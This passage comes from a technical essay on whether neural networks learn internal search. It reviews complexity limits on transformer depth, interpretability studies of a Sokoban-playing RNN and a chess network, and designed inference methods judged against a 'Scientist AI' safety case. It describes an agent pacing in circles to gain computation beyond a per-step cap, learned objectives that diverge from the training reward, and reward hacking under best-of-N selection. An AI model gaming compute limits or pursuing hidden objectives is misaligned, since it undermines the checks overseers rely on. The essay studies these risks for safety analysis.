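| About log n loops, with blank tokens | Exactly TC¹ | Yes |
| About n written tokens | At least what a Turing machine does in about n steps | Yes |
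| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P | Yes |

The table assumes that precision grows as log n. Even if the number of loops grew as a power of log n, padded transformers could not solve every problem in P, unless all of those problems turn out to have fast parallel solutions. Long written chains are therefore the most powerful option in theory, but they are slow.

### What training finds

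All the positive results are constructions, in which a mathematician chooses the weights. They don't show that training would find those weights, as Merrill and Sabharwal warn about their own results. The negative results do apply to trained networks, because a network can't learn what no setting of its weights can represent.

For rearrangements of five objects, training results come fairly close to the theory. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest sequence on which the best model at each depth was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in the most layer-efficient of their theoretical constructions. Extra width helped far less, since doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven rearrangements to the sequence.

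He and colleagues also trained small transformers to answer without writing out intermediate results. These could track about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, and these limits hardly depended on input length. The networks had received the correct running answer at every position during training, so a lack of feedback did not cause the limits. Four-layer networks that wrote out every intermediate result got all sequences right at lengths up to 128, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing.

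But training also failed to find solutions that were well within the networks' capacity. He and colleagues trained some networks to write down only every k-th result, so that each pass had to combine k rearrangements. None did better than guessing. Limited capacity is very unlikely to explain this, since a network of the same depth tracked about 30 rearrangements in one pass. On another task, which a fixed-depth circuit can in principle solve perfectly, networks without a chain got only a quarter of the long sequences right.

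Large language models are even further from the theoretical limit. When He and colleagues put the rearrangement task into words, the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3-32B, even with its full chain of thought, solved 62% of problems with four rearrangements and 29% of those with eight. None of the models they tested scored above 3% when filler replaced the chain of thought.

They also replaced the chain with filler on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the accuracy of four open models fell by between 52 and 60 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the problems require serial steps, because nobody knows the ceiling for MATH-500, and a model that has learned to reason in writing may do worse without the chain than a model trained to answer at once.

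### Serial steps and internal search

A network can take many steps in sequence without searching. The chain that tracks the cups needs n sequential steps, but it never compares candidates and has no objective. Under the theorems, it falls in the same class as a chain of equal length that tests one plan after another and keeps the best. The theorems measure how much computation a network can do, so they cannot show whether it is optimizing anything.

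A network can sometimes do an exhaustive search in a single pass. To prove that padding reaches all of TC⁰, Merrill and Sabharwal give every possible combination of values its own blank token. The network tests all the combinations at once, and a single attention step then counts how many passed. With an input of 1,000 tokens, it could test a million pairs of positions, which is about 20 bits of search in Hubinger and colleagues' measure. This would require a million blank tokens, so width limits this kind of search more than depth does.

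A fixed number of layers therefore does little to stop a network from choosing among many candidates when it can judge each one quickly. It limits search more when each step depends on the result of the last, as when a planner tries an approach, sees why it fails and changes course. Some of these searches still have parallel shortcuts. For example, the doubling method can find a route in about log₂ n rounds, without exploring one road after another.

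The barrier is also weaker for inputs of limited size, the only kind real networks receive. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track n swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 29 layers can track 64 swaps and 77 can track 262,144. For routes, 32 layers are enough for a map with 128 places, and 80 are enough for one with about two billion. If the places stand for situations and the roads for actions, a route is a plan, so a network of ordinary depth could check whether a plan of up to 127 actions leads to a given goal. The required width is again large, at about two million blank tokens for a map with 128 places and about 10²⁸ for one with two billion.

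A theorem about unbounded inputs can also leave out a change that matters in practice. Going from five loops to ten doesn't change the complexity class, since ten is still a fixed number, but in the looped construction for the cups it raises the limit from 32 swaps to 1,024. A developer therefore can't use the complexity class to determine whether five more loops would allow a dangerous search.

The impossibility claims could also be wrong. If TC⁰ = NC¹, a fixed-depth transformer with enough blank tokens could track the cups at every length. Few theorists expect the two classes to be equal, and the impossibility is already proven for networks with constant precision.

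The theorems still strengthen one part of the case for a fixed budget. Unlike the argument from scarcity, the limit on depth doesn't depend on what training favours. Even a hidden optimizer inside a single pass cannot carry out a long computation that has no parallel shortcut, even if doing so would serve its objective.

That protection weakens with every written token, and a chain of polynomial length can run any algorithm in P, including a planner with its own objective. But a plan made of 60 yes-or-no choices has 2⁶⁰ versions, about a billion billion, and no chain of realistic length could try them all. A reasoning network that planned well would have to rely on learned heuristics to decide which plans to consider, and we can't tell from the theorems which heuristics training would produce.

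## Do trained networks search internally, and does more time strengthen the search?

Theorems can show what a network is able to compute, but researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out what they learn to compute. Most of the detailed evidence comes from games, because their rules are exact. Researchers therefore know what a plan would look like and can check whether a network's activations contain one.

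### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless early push can make the level unsolvable.

The most closely studied player is DRC(3,3), a type of network that Arthur Guez and co-authors introduced in 2019. It has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It applies its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation, and its hidden state carries over from one move to the next. It learned by reinforcement learning, without being given the rules or a planning procedure. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

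In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for a plan using probes, which are simple models trained to predict one fact from a network's hidden state. Their best probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. It correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the hidden state to make the probe read a different direction. The box then moved in that direction in 49% of cases. Some of the failed edits would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, and the network tended not to follow such edits. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a dead end.

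Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found similar plans in a DRC network that they trained themselves. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the hidden state to make the network choose the long one. This worked in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer, when the route was the agent's own walking route, and in 56–81% when it was a route along which the agent pushed a box. Edits in random directions worked in at most about a third of attempts.

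Guez and co-authors had already found that the network solves more levels if it gets time to think before its first move. In a "thinking step", the network sees the same board again and updates its hidden state, but its chosen move isn't carried out. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps, which add 54 layers of sequential computation, raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

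During these steps, the plan that the probe reads becomes longer and more accurate. Without the extra time, on levels it could solve only with it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one such level, without it, the network started with the wrong box and blocked the way for another. After six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both.

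Bush and colleagues also followed the network through training. It began to benefit from extra time around when probes could first decode a good plan from its hidden state. This correlation makes it more likely that the extra time helps by improving the plan, but doesn't prove it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent can also gain computing time through its own moves. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a four-step circle lowers the reward by 0.4 and leaves the agent and boxes where they were. But it gives the network 36 more layers of computation. If finishing the level earns 10, the circle makes up for its penalty once it raises the chance of finishing by four percentage points (ignoring the rewards for single boxes and the training method's discount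 on later rewards).

Several experiments support this explanation. Most circles begin in the first five steps, when a mistake does the most damage. The probed plan is worse than usual when a circle starts, and it then improves about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments outside circles. When the researchers gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path as in the original run for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

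They then trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These versions stood still more often and circled less, and the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed about the same. Some circles are probably accidents, but most seem to happen because they give the network more time to compute.

The agent's pacing doesn't show that the network intends to gain time. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was moving in a circle did poorly, which suggests that the hidden state doesn't represent pacing as such. Training may simply have favoured harmless moves whenever the plan is unfinished.

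Pacing matters for any safety argument that relies on a cap on computation per step. DRC(3,3) never exceeds nine layers per move, but it gets more computation for the same decision by making more moves. This requires a memory that lasts from one step to the next and a way to take a step that changes nothing important. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues also trained on Sokoban can't benefit from pacing, because it has no loops and starts from scratch at every move.

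Scientist AI's stateless design likewise removes the memory between queries. But written reasoning serves as memory within each answer, so if a model also controls the length of its reasoning, limiting the computation in each pass does not limit the total computation used for the answer.

### Holding a plan and searching among plans

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A network can therefore have a plan without having searched for it, just as a driver who knows the way to work can follow it without comparing routes.

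They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in this sense. The network sometimes changes its plan, for instance by first representing one route for a box and later another. But they found no sign that it held several plans at once, and no numbers in the hidden state that matched the values of different plans. The network also did not need more thinking steps on levels that take a standard search algorithm longer to solve. They acknowledge that it might search with a heuristic they failed to recognize.

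The follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), makes that possibility look more likely. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of the same network. Its hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased the values these channels carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37.

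The network builds a route in these channels step by step. It marks a first move beside each box and a last move beside each target, then extends both ends by applying the same small rule at every square. The rule gives more weight to going straight than to turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue. Where a path meets a wall, the rule produces a negative number that spreads back along the path and weakens it until an alternative can take over. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

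In one test level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at first with almost equal strength, but one disappeared within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. In another level, the path from the target ran into a wall, and the network backed up to an earlier turn. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network produced a route straight through the wall instead of backing up.

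Bush and colleagues had described the same behaviour, though not its mechanism, as a parallel search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The mechanism also helps explain why time matters, because each application of the layers extends a path by only a few squares. The researchers built zigzag levels of various sizes and adapted the network's output to larger boards. The network solved these levels up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16, no matter how many thinking steps it had. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.2, it solved levels up to 25 × 25. More time alone presumably hadn't helped because the paths were too weak to hold together over long distances.

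Based on these findings, Taufeeque and colleagues call DRC(3,3) a mesa-optimizer that acts towards a goal, and say that this settles whether such systems exist. All four researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, which leaned towards the opposite conclusion. The change in their conclusion depends on what counts as a plan and as an evaluation. The competing routes are plans only if fragments of a path qualify, which the 2024 definition allows. The evaluation is harder to locate because no number in the path channels represents a route's expected reward. A path strengthens when it connects to a target and weakens when it hits a wall, and the network selects short routes only because they connect sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

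Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer strictly, as a system with an explicitly represented objective, and it is doubtful that markers at the targets and walls amount to one. The network fits better with Wentworth's broader sense of "search", a general method that examines few candidates. Its learned preferences also differ slightly from the training reward, which penalizes every step, because the path channels do not record length. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is a small real example of training producing an objective that nobody specified.

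### Look-ahead in a single pass

A network can hold a plan without a loop or a memory. A probe on the ResNet's hidden state predicted 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead, and the plan formed in the network's early and middle layers. The ResNet solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for DRC(3,3), even though it had more than twice as many parameters.

The best evidence from a larger network comes from chess. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written search, but its network plays well without the search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move after one pass through 15 transformer layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies it on 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight,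 a pawn captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate.

The network represents each square separately, so the researchers could replace its internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. They did this for the square where the third move would end, which is the rook's square in the example. In a middle layer, this lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing the numbers for an ordinary square had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

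The researchers traced part of the route this information takes. One attention head, a component that copies information between squares, often passes it from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%.

Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, not whether it compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports signs of both deeper look-ahead and comparison. Probes could read some information about the seventh move (counting both players' moves), though with low accuracy. In puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose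 the other. This is closer to search, but it involves very few candidates.

A network can look ahead and still output the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the chess network would have chosen after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, including some with a forced checkmate in two, the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions, but the last layers shifted towards safer-looking moves and away from sacrifices. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values in the opposite direction, it chose the correct move in 72% of these puzzles.

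### Learning from examples inside a pass

Besides planning moves, a network could optimize internally to fit an explanation to the evidence in its input, which is a more obvious use for an inference network. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, von Oswald and co-authors argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023) that transformers do this when they perform linear regression on examples in their input.

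A small case shows how layers could do it. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (x, y) that follow y = wx, and the network has to predict y for a new x. The pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the correct w is 2. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly applies

w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ,

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The second adds 0.5 and the third 0.25, so w goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and each step halves the remaining error.

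After the first step, the prediction for a new x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx), a sum over the examples that weights each yᵢ by the match between xᵢ and x. A simplified attention layer computes sums of this form, so one layer can perform one step, and further layers can perform more. In a network that works this way, adding layers or loops would strengthen the internal optimization. MesaNet, a later design, deliberately builds such an optimization into its layers.

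The objective here is to fit the examples, which is what a designer would want from an inference network. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this is mesa-optimization in a sense but say it is not agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues add that many studies of learning from examples in the input look at networks' outputs rather than how they compute them. This is a weakness because different regression methods soon give nearly the same predictions. A network can also solve a task without an algorithm, even when an obvious one exists. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Nikankin and co-authors that networks can solve arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

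There is less evidence about planning in language models. Researchers can read information about later words from a language model's hidden state, but Jenner and colleagues point out that the study showing this did not focus on whether the information influences the next word. They also warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from chess. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize for a goal.

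### What carries over to an inference network

The Sokoban players learned from rewards for acting, whereas an inference network learns to match probabilities. But the chess network learned to plan without rewards, so the safety argument can't assume that only rewards produce planning. Its training was supervised, on searches that an earlier version of the engine had run. If a search made 600 of its 800 visits to one move, the network's target for that move was 0.75. The network was trained with the same kind of penalty as in the lawn example, −Σ p log q, where p is a move's share of the visits and q is the network's probability for it.

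The chess network learned to look ahead even though it was trained only to match probabilities. Those probabilities came from a procedure that looks ahead in order to win, so looking ahead was a good way to predict them. An inference network's training is similar when its data record the choices of people or machines that plan, as much of the data for a system like Scientist AI would. Data about rainfall or chemical reactions don't come from a planner, so the chess result gives little reason to expect look-ahead on those questions. The result fits Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that predicting optimizers may teach a network to reason about optimization, but it does not show whether the network would reuse that ability for a search of its own.

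On the overridden puzzles, the engine's own search put on average 93% of its visits on the correct move, but in one forced checkmate the network's final probability for that move was only 5.8%. An inference network could likewise compute the right answer internally and still output a badly wrong probability.

These studies are evidence against the strongest version of the argument for a fixed budget, which says that a small number of steps prevents planning altogether. Nine layers and 1.29 million parameters were enough for plans 50 steps long, though on a small board with four boxes. The results fit better with the weaker version, which says that the budget keeps search short. But Sokoban and chess favour planning more than most prediction tasks do, and the chess puzzles were selected because heuristics fail on them.

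It is harder to judge whether more time would strengthen planning in an inference network. Extra time strengthened planning in DRC(3,3), but that network had carried its hidden state from move to move throughout training and so had learned to use extra steps. The chess network can't run for longer than its 15 layers. Its rating is about 1,050 if its move is read off after ten layers, compared with 2,270 after all 15, but this shows only that it needs the layers it was trained with. Repeating the layers of a network trained only on single passes might do nothing useful. Looped models are a closer match to DRC(3,3) because their training includes the repetition.

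Pacing depends even more on how a network is trained. It helped in Sokoban because the reward came at the end of a level and the network could influence how many steps it took to get there. An inference network with a fixed number of passes and a separate penalty for each answer gains nothing by stalling. The same incentive returns if developers let the network control how long it reasons and reward it for the result.

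None of these studies reports a network that pursued anything beyond the level or position it was given. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Sokoban network's actions in one level could not change which level came next, and the chess network's moves had no effect on the games it learned from. A predictor whose answers people act on would be in a different situation if its training ever rewarded it for the consequences.

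## How does running a known optimization procedure differ from learning one?

Researchers had to use probes, edit the hidden state and study the weights closely to find out how one small Sokoban network plans. Whether it searches still depends on how search is defined. A developer who wants search at answer time can avoid much of this difficulty by using explicit optimization, in which a designer writes the procedure and the objective, and the search runs outside the learned weights.

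Hubinger and colleagues discuss a halfway version, which they call hard-coded optimization. The network supplies only the objective, and written code does the searching. The more optimization the code does, the less a network gains by learning to do its own. They suggest that this might make mesa-optimizers less useful, which is weaker than saying that it would prevent them. Since their version leaves the objective to training, a search can be designed in one respect and learned in another. Four questions help to separate the two:

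- Who wrote the objective, a designer or training?
- Can people read it and tell what it favours?
- Does the procedure have a known limit, meaning an answer that it provably approaches as compute grows?
- Does anything reveal an error in a particular answer?

The planning that the Sokoban network learned is harder to analyze than a known optimization procedure. Its objective came from training, and researchers could interpret it only in part. No theorem establishes what more thinking time will lead to, and often the only sign of a bad plan was that the network failed the level.

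### Refining an estimate with a written formula

Suppose evidence x has two possible explanations, A and B. A stated model gives a probability of 0.1 to A and x together, and the same to B and x. The total probability of x is then 0.2, so each explanation has a posterior probability of 0.5. But an inference network outputs 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

A standard formula for judging such an answer is

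L = Σ q(z) log [p(x, z) / q(z)],

where q(z) is the network's probability for explanation z and p(x, z) is the model's probability for z and the evidence together. Here L is 0.8 log(0.1/0.8) + 0.2 log(0.1/0.2), or about −1.80. Its highest possible value is log 0.2, about −1.61, which it reaches only when q equals the posterior. The network therefore falls short by 0.19. Calculating L doesn't require knowing the posterior, so it can rank two estimates even when nobody knows the right answer. In large problems the ceiling is also unknown, and L alone does not show how far an estimate is from the truth.

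Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divided this shortfall into two parts. The approximation gap arises because the network can only output certain shapes of distribution, such as bell curves. The amortization gap arises because one network has to produce the estimates for every input. To measure the amortization gap, they optimized the estimate separately for each image until L stopped improving, then compared the result with the network's estimate.

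For handwritten digits, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats (units of natural logarithm) and the amortization gap 1.34. For small photographs they were 14.75 and 37.47. A larger network reduced the amortization gap on pictures of clothing from 4.22 nats to 3.09, but most of the gap remained.

Semi-amortized inference narrows the gap by starting from the network's estimate and moving it uphill on L. In the example, the slope of L at q is log((1 − q)/q), where q is the probability of A. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate goes from 0.8 to 0.66, 0.59 and 0.56, and continues towards 0.5. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues tested this in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) on artificial sequences from a known model, where the best achievable score was about 19.63 (lower is better). A network alone scored 21.77, and 20 uphill steps from a random start scored 22.33. Combining the two, by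 taking 20 steps from a network's estimate, scored 20.13.

Kim and colleagues trained the network on the value of L after refinement, so that it would learn to provide good starting points for refinement. In runs where they didn't limit the size of the gradients, the system came to rely too much on the refinement and the network's own estimates got worse. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a network learns to do less of a task when code does more of it, although here the network lost accuracy rather than an internal search. A developer therefore can't always switch off the refinement later and expect the network to do well.

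Refinement of this kind may reach only a local peak of L, and it can't leave the family of distributions the network uses. It also isn't always the best option. *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders* (2020) reports that a single pass through a mixture of networks fit new data better than existing semi-amortized methods, with much less computation per answer.

 

### Correcting the network's proposals

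Importance sampling, which corrected the lawn example earlier, has a stronger guarantee. It weights each draw by w = p(x, z)/q(z), so a draw of A gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and a draw of B gets 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Among 100 draws, about 80 will be A and 20 will be B, so each explanation has a total weight of about 10 and a corrected estimate of 0.5.

The correction has a price, because a few heavy draws now count for much more than the others. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

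(Σw)² / Σw² = 20² / (80 × 0.125² + 20 × 0.5²) = 400 / 6.25 = 64

The 100 draws are about as informative as 64 draws from the correct posterior, an efficiency of 64%. If the network matched the posterior exactly, every draw would have the same weight and the efficiency would be 100%.

Now suppose a third explanation, C, has a joint probability of 0.2 with the evidence. The correct posterior is 0.5 for C and 0.25 each for A and B. If the network never proposes C, drawing more samples will not recover it. The corrected estimate stays at 0.5 each for A and B, and the efficiency stays at 64%, so the usual warning sign, a drop in efficiency, is missing.

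If the network instead gives C a probability of 0.001, the correction needs many draws to work. With 100 draws, there is about a 90% chance that C never appears. In 10,000 draws it will appear about ten times, each with a weight of 200, and the estimate for C will be close to 0.5. The efficiency will fall to about 0.4%, so users can see that the network's proposals were poor.

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to signals from merging black holes. An explanation is a set of 15 numbers, including the black holes' masses, spins and position in the sky. The network proposes 100,000 such sets for each signal, and a physical model of the waves supplies the weights. With the slower of two wave models, this took about ten hours per signal, compared with several months for standard samplers.

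For one signal, the network's largest error in any single quantity, relative to a standard sampler, was 53.4 thousandths of a nat. The correction reduced it to 2.2, close to the threshold of 2 below which specialists treat two posteriors as indistinguishable. Across 42 signals, the median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster wave model and 4.4% with the slower one. Efficiency fell to about 0.001% on a burst of detector noise with no signal, and to about 0.01% on data the researchers had corrupted to mislead the network.

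Dax and colleagues expect few missed explanations because their training penalty, −log q as in the lawn example, becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to something that occurs. Training on L offers no such protection. In the example with C, the penalty for ignoring C completely is only log 2, or about 0.69. Even so, the −log q penalty covers only explanations that the simulator generates, and the weights correct the network only towards the posterior under the stated physics. One of the 42 signals may not fit either wave model well.

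Particle methods spread the correction over many stages, which helps when the network's proposals are crude. Code keeps a population of candidate explanations, called particles, and brings in the evidence gradually. At each stage it updates the particles' weights, usually copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights, and may move particles at random so that they can reach explanations that were not proposed. Annealed importance sampling is similar but leaves out the copying. Cremer and colleagues used it to estimate the ceiling of L, with 100 chains each passing through 10,000 intermediate distributions. They started the chains from the prior instead of the network's proposals so that gaps in those proposals would not affect the result.

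### Partly learned procedures

In iterative amortized inference, the designer writes the objective L, but training produces the rule that improves the estimate. Marino and colleagues trained such a rule on 16 steps per image and found that its estimates stayed stable over hundreds of steps. On average, it reached better estimates faster than conventional optimizers. No theorem guarantees that a learned rule will stop at a peak of L. But code can calculate L before and after each step and reject any step that lowers it, although a faulty rule may still waste time.

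The formula for L can contain a learned part. In the image experiments, p(x, z) came from a second network trained alongside the inference network, and Cremer and colleagues found that this second network adapts to the kind of approximation used in training. People can read the formula in such a system, but not everything that determines its value. In the black-hole case, by contrast, p(x, z) comes from physics.

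Energy-based models go further and learn the whole objective. A network assigns each answer a number called its energy, and the answer's probability is proportional to e^(−energy), so lower energy means higher probability. A known procedure such as MCMC then samples from these probabilities. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and should have equal energies, but training has left A's too low by 1.39. Since e^1.39 is about 4, A becomes four times as probable as B. Running the sampler longer doesn't correct this error, because its samples converge to the probabilities set by the learned energies, 0.8 and 0.2, instead of 0.5 each.

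In tree search, code decides which line of play to explore next. A common rule, PUCT, picks the option with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(1 + T) / (1 + n),

where Q is the value found so far, P is a prior probability, n is the number of visits to this option, T is the total number of visits and c is a constant. In the programs for Go and chess that Hubinger and colleagues describe, learned networks guide a search of this kind. Suppose that P is 0.99 for one move and 0.01 for another, c is 1, the first move keeps a value of 0.5 and an unvisited move counts as 0. The search will then visit the first move about 2,700 times before it tries the second. If P were zero, it would never try it, just as importance sampling never recovers C.

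The rules of chess limit the damage from a bad learned evaluation. Once a search follows a line to checkmate, it no longer needs the network's evaluation of that line, and more searching can expose a bad evaluation. On the puzzles where the chess network's final layers overrode the right move, the engine's search still put most of its visits on that move. In a forecast about a new drug or a bank, the search can't reach a known outcome like checkmate, so the result still depends partly on the learned evaluation.

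A network can also contain a designed optimization. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built a language model whose layers each solve a regression problem. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the earlier example, a direct solution gives w = Σxy / Σx² = 10/5 = 2 without the repeated steps of gradient descent. MesaNet's layers solve for many unknowns with the conjugate gradient method, a standard solver that approaches the exact solution and can stop when the error is small enough. A billion-parameter model trained with 30 solver steps did equally well with an average of about nine when it used such a stopping rule.

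Extra solver steps in MesaNet stop having any effect once a layer has solved its regression, whereas extra loops in a looped model have no such definite end. Training still chooses the numbers that go into each regression, so von Oswald and colleagues relate their design to mesa-optimization, noting that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. The remaining error shows whether the solver has finished, but not whether solving that regression was useful.

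Test-time training changes a network's weights while the network works on a question. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on a single problem, with 50 rounds of 512 attempted solutions each. The designer writes the reward, such as the inverse of a program's running time. For one graphics-chip program, the method reduced the running time to 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. A training run costs about $500.

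The training objective, log E[e^(βR)], favours rare successes, where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the preference. A strategy that always earns 1 has a higher average reward than one that earns 2 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, but with β = 5 the objective gives the steady strategy 5 and the risky one about 7.7. This suits a search for one excellent program, which can then be run and timed, but would suit an inference network badly because calibration depends on all of the network's answers.

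A developer can read the reward in this method but not what the weights learn from it. Keeping the changed weights for later questions would also make the system stateful, which a developer can avoid by discarding them after each problem. *CURIO* (2026) also adds a learned part to the training signal by using a network's prediction errors to encourage exploration.

| Method | Who wrote the objective? | Can people read it? | Known limit with more compute | What can reveal an error? |
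|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a stated model | Designer | Yes | The posterior, if the proposals cover it | Low efficiency, unless the network omits an explanation |
| Semi-amortized inference | Designer, apart from any learned model in L | Yes, apart from any learned model | At best a peak of L | A better L from another estimate |
| Iterative amortized inference | Designer, apart from any learned model in L | Yes, apart from any learned model | None guaranteed | L before and after each step |
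| Energy-based model with MCMC | Training | No, only its scores | The probabilities implied by the learned energies | Evidence from outside the model |
| Tree search with learned evaluations | The rules at the end of a game, training before that | In part | Best play, if the search covers every line to its end | Deeper search |
| MesaNet layer | Designer for the formula, training for its inputs | The formula only | The exact regression solution | Remaining solver error, for unfinished solving only |
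| Test-time training on a written reward | Designer | The reward, but not what the weights learn | None guaranteed | Checking the finished solution |

### How a hidden objective gets into designed code

Importance sampling protects well against a biased network if the model used to compute the weights is correct. Dividing by q removes the network's bias, whether its 0.8 for A came from an error or a hidden objective. The network can still distort the result by never proposing an explanation, or by proposing it so rarely that a realistic number of draws misses it.

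This protection disappears if a learned model with the same bias supplies the weights. If this model assigns joint probabilities with the evidence of 0.16 for A and 0.04 for B, instead of 0.1 each, the weights are 0.16/0.8 and 0.04/0.2, both equal to 0.2. The efficiency is then 100%, but the estimate stays at 0.8. Scientist AI could have a similar problem because its inference machine would learn largely from examples generated by the world model. Checking one against the other would not reveal errors they share.

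Hubinger and colleagues see an advantage in training a score directly and leaving the search to code. Training then penalizes each wrong prediction of the objective, even one that happens to produce good behaviour, so a wrong objective is less likely to persist. But they note that the training data still don't determine what the score will be in unfamiliar situations. If every door in training was red, a learned score may measure redness. A correct path-finding program would then lead the agent to a red object that isn't a door, and inspecting the program wouldn't reveal the error.

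Hand-coding a search procedure also doesn't prevent a network from learning to search. Leela Chess Zero has a hand-written search, yet its network learned to look ahead. The hand-written search may still have reduced how much the network needed to learn.

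## What happens when many hypotheses are searched against a learned scorer?

The simplest way to add search to an inference network is best-of-N, which takes a few lines of code. One network proposes N hypotheses, a learned scorer rates how likely each one is given the evidence, and the code keeps the one with the highest rating. The first network only draws samples and the scorer rates each hypothesis separately, so neither has to plan or compare anything, and the search comes entirely from keeping the maximum.

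### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N returns high-scoring hypotheses more often than a single draw would. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the hypotheses the search returns, where p is a hypothesis's probability under the search and q is its probability in a single draw. If the search made everything it returns ten times as probable, the divergence would be log 10, or 2.3 nats.

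For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

We can derive this by ranking all possible hypotheses by score and defining u as the share of single draws that score lower than a given hypothesis. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, u has density N·u^(N−1), which is N at u = 1 and close to zero over most of the range. The average log of this density over best-of-N draws is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/N.

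The bound is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,024, so using 64 times as many candidates raises it by only about four nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had used as an exact value, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The proof assumes a finite number of possible answers and no tied scores. The bound is close to the true value when the same answer rarely comes up twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 for 16 draws and a δ of one in a million. Long written hypotheses may well meet this condition, but short answers don't. The paper's counterexample has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

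The same example shows that a small divergence is weak evidence of good calibration. With 16 draws, the highest-scoring answer is returned with probability 0.99998 instead of 0.5, even though the divergence is less than 0.7 nats.

### How much of the winning score is error?

In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies this "winner's curse" to best-of-N, where comparing more candidates makes the search more likely to pick one whose score is far too high.

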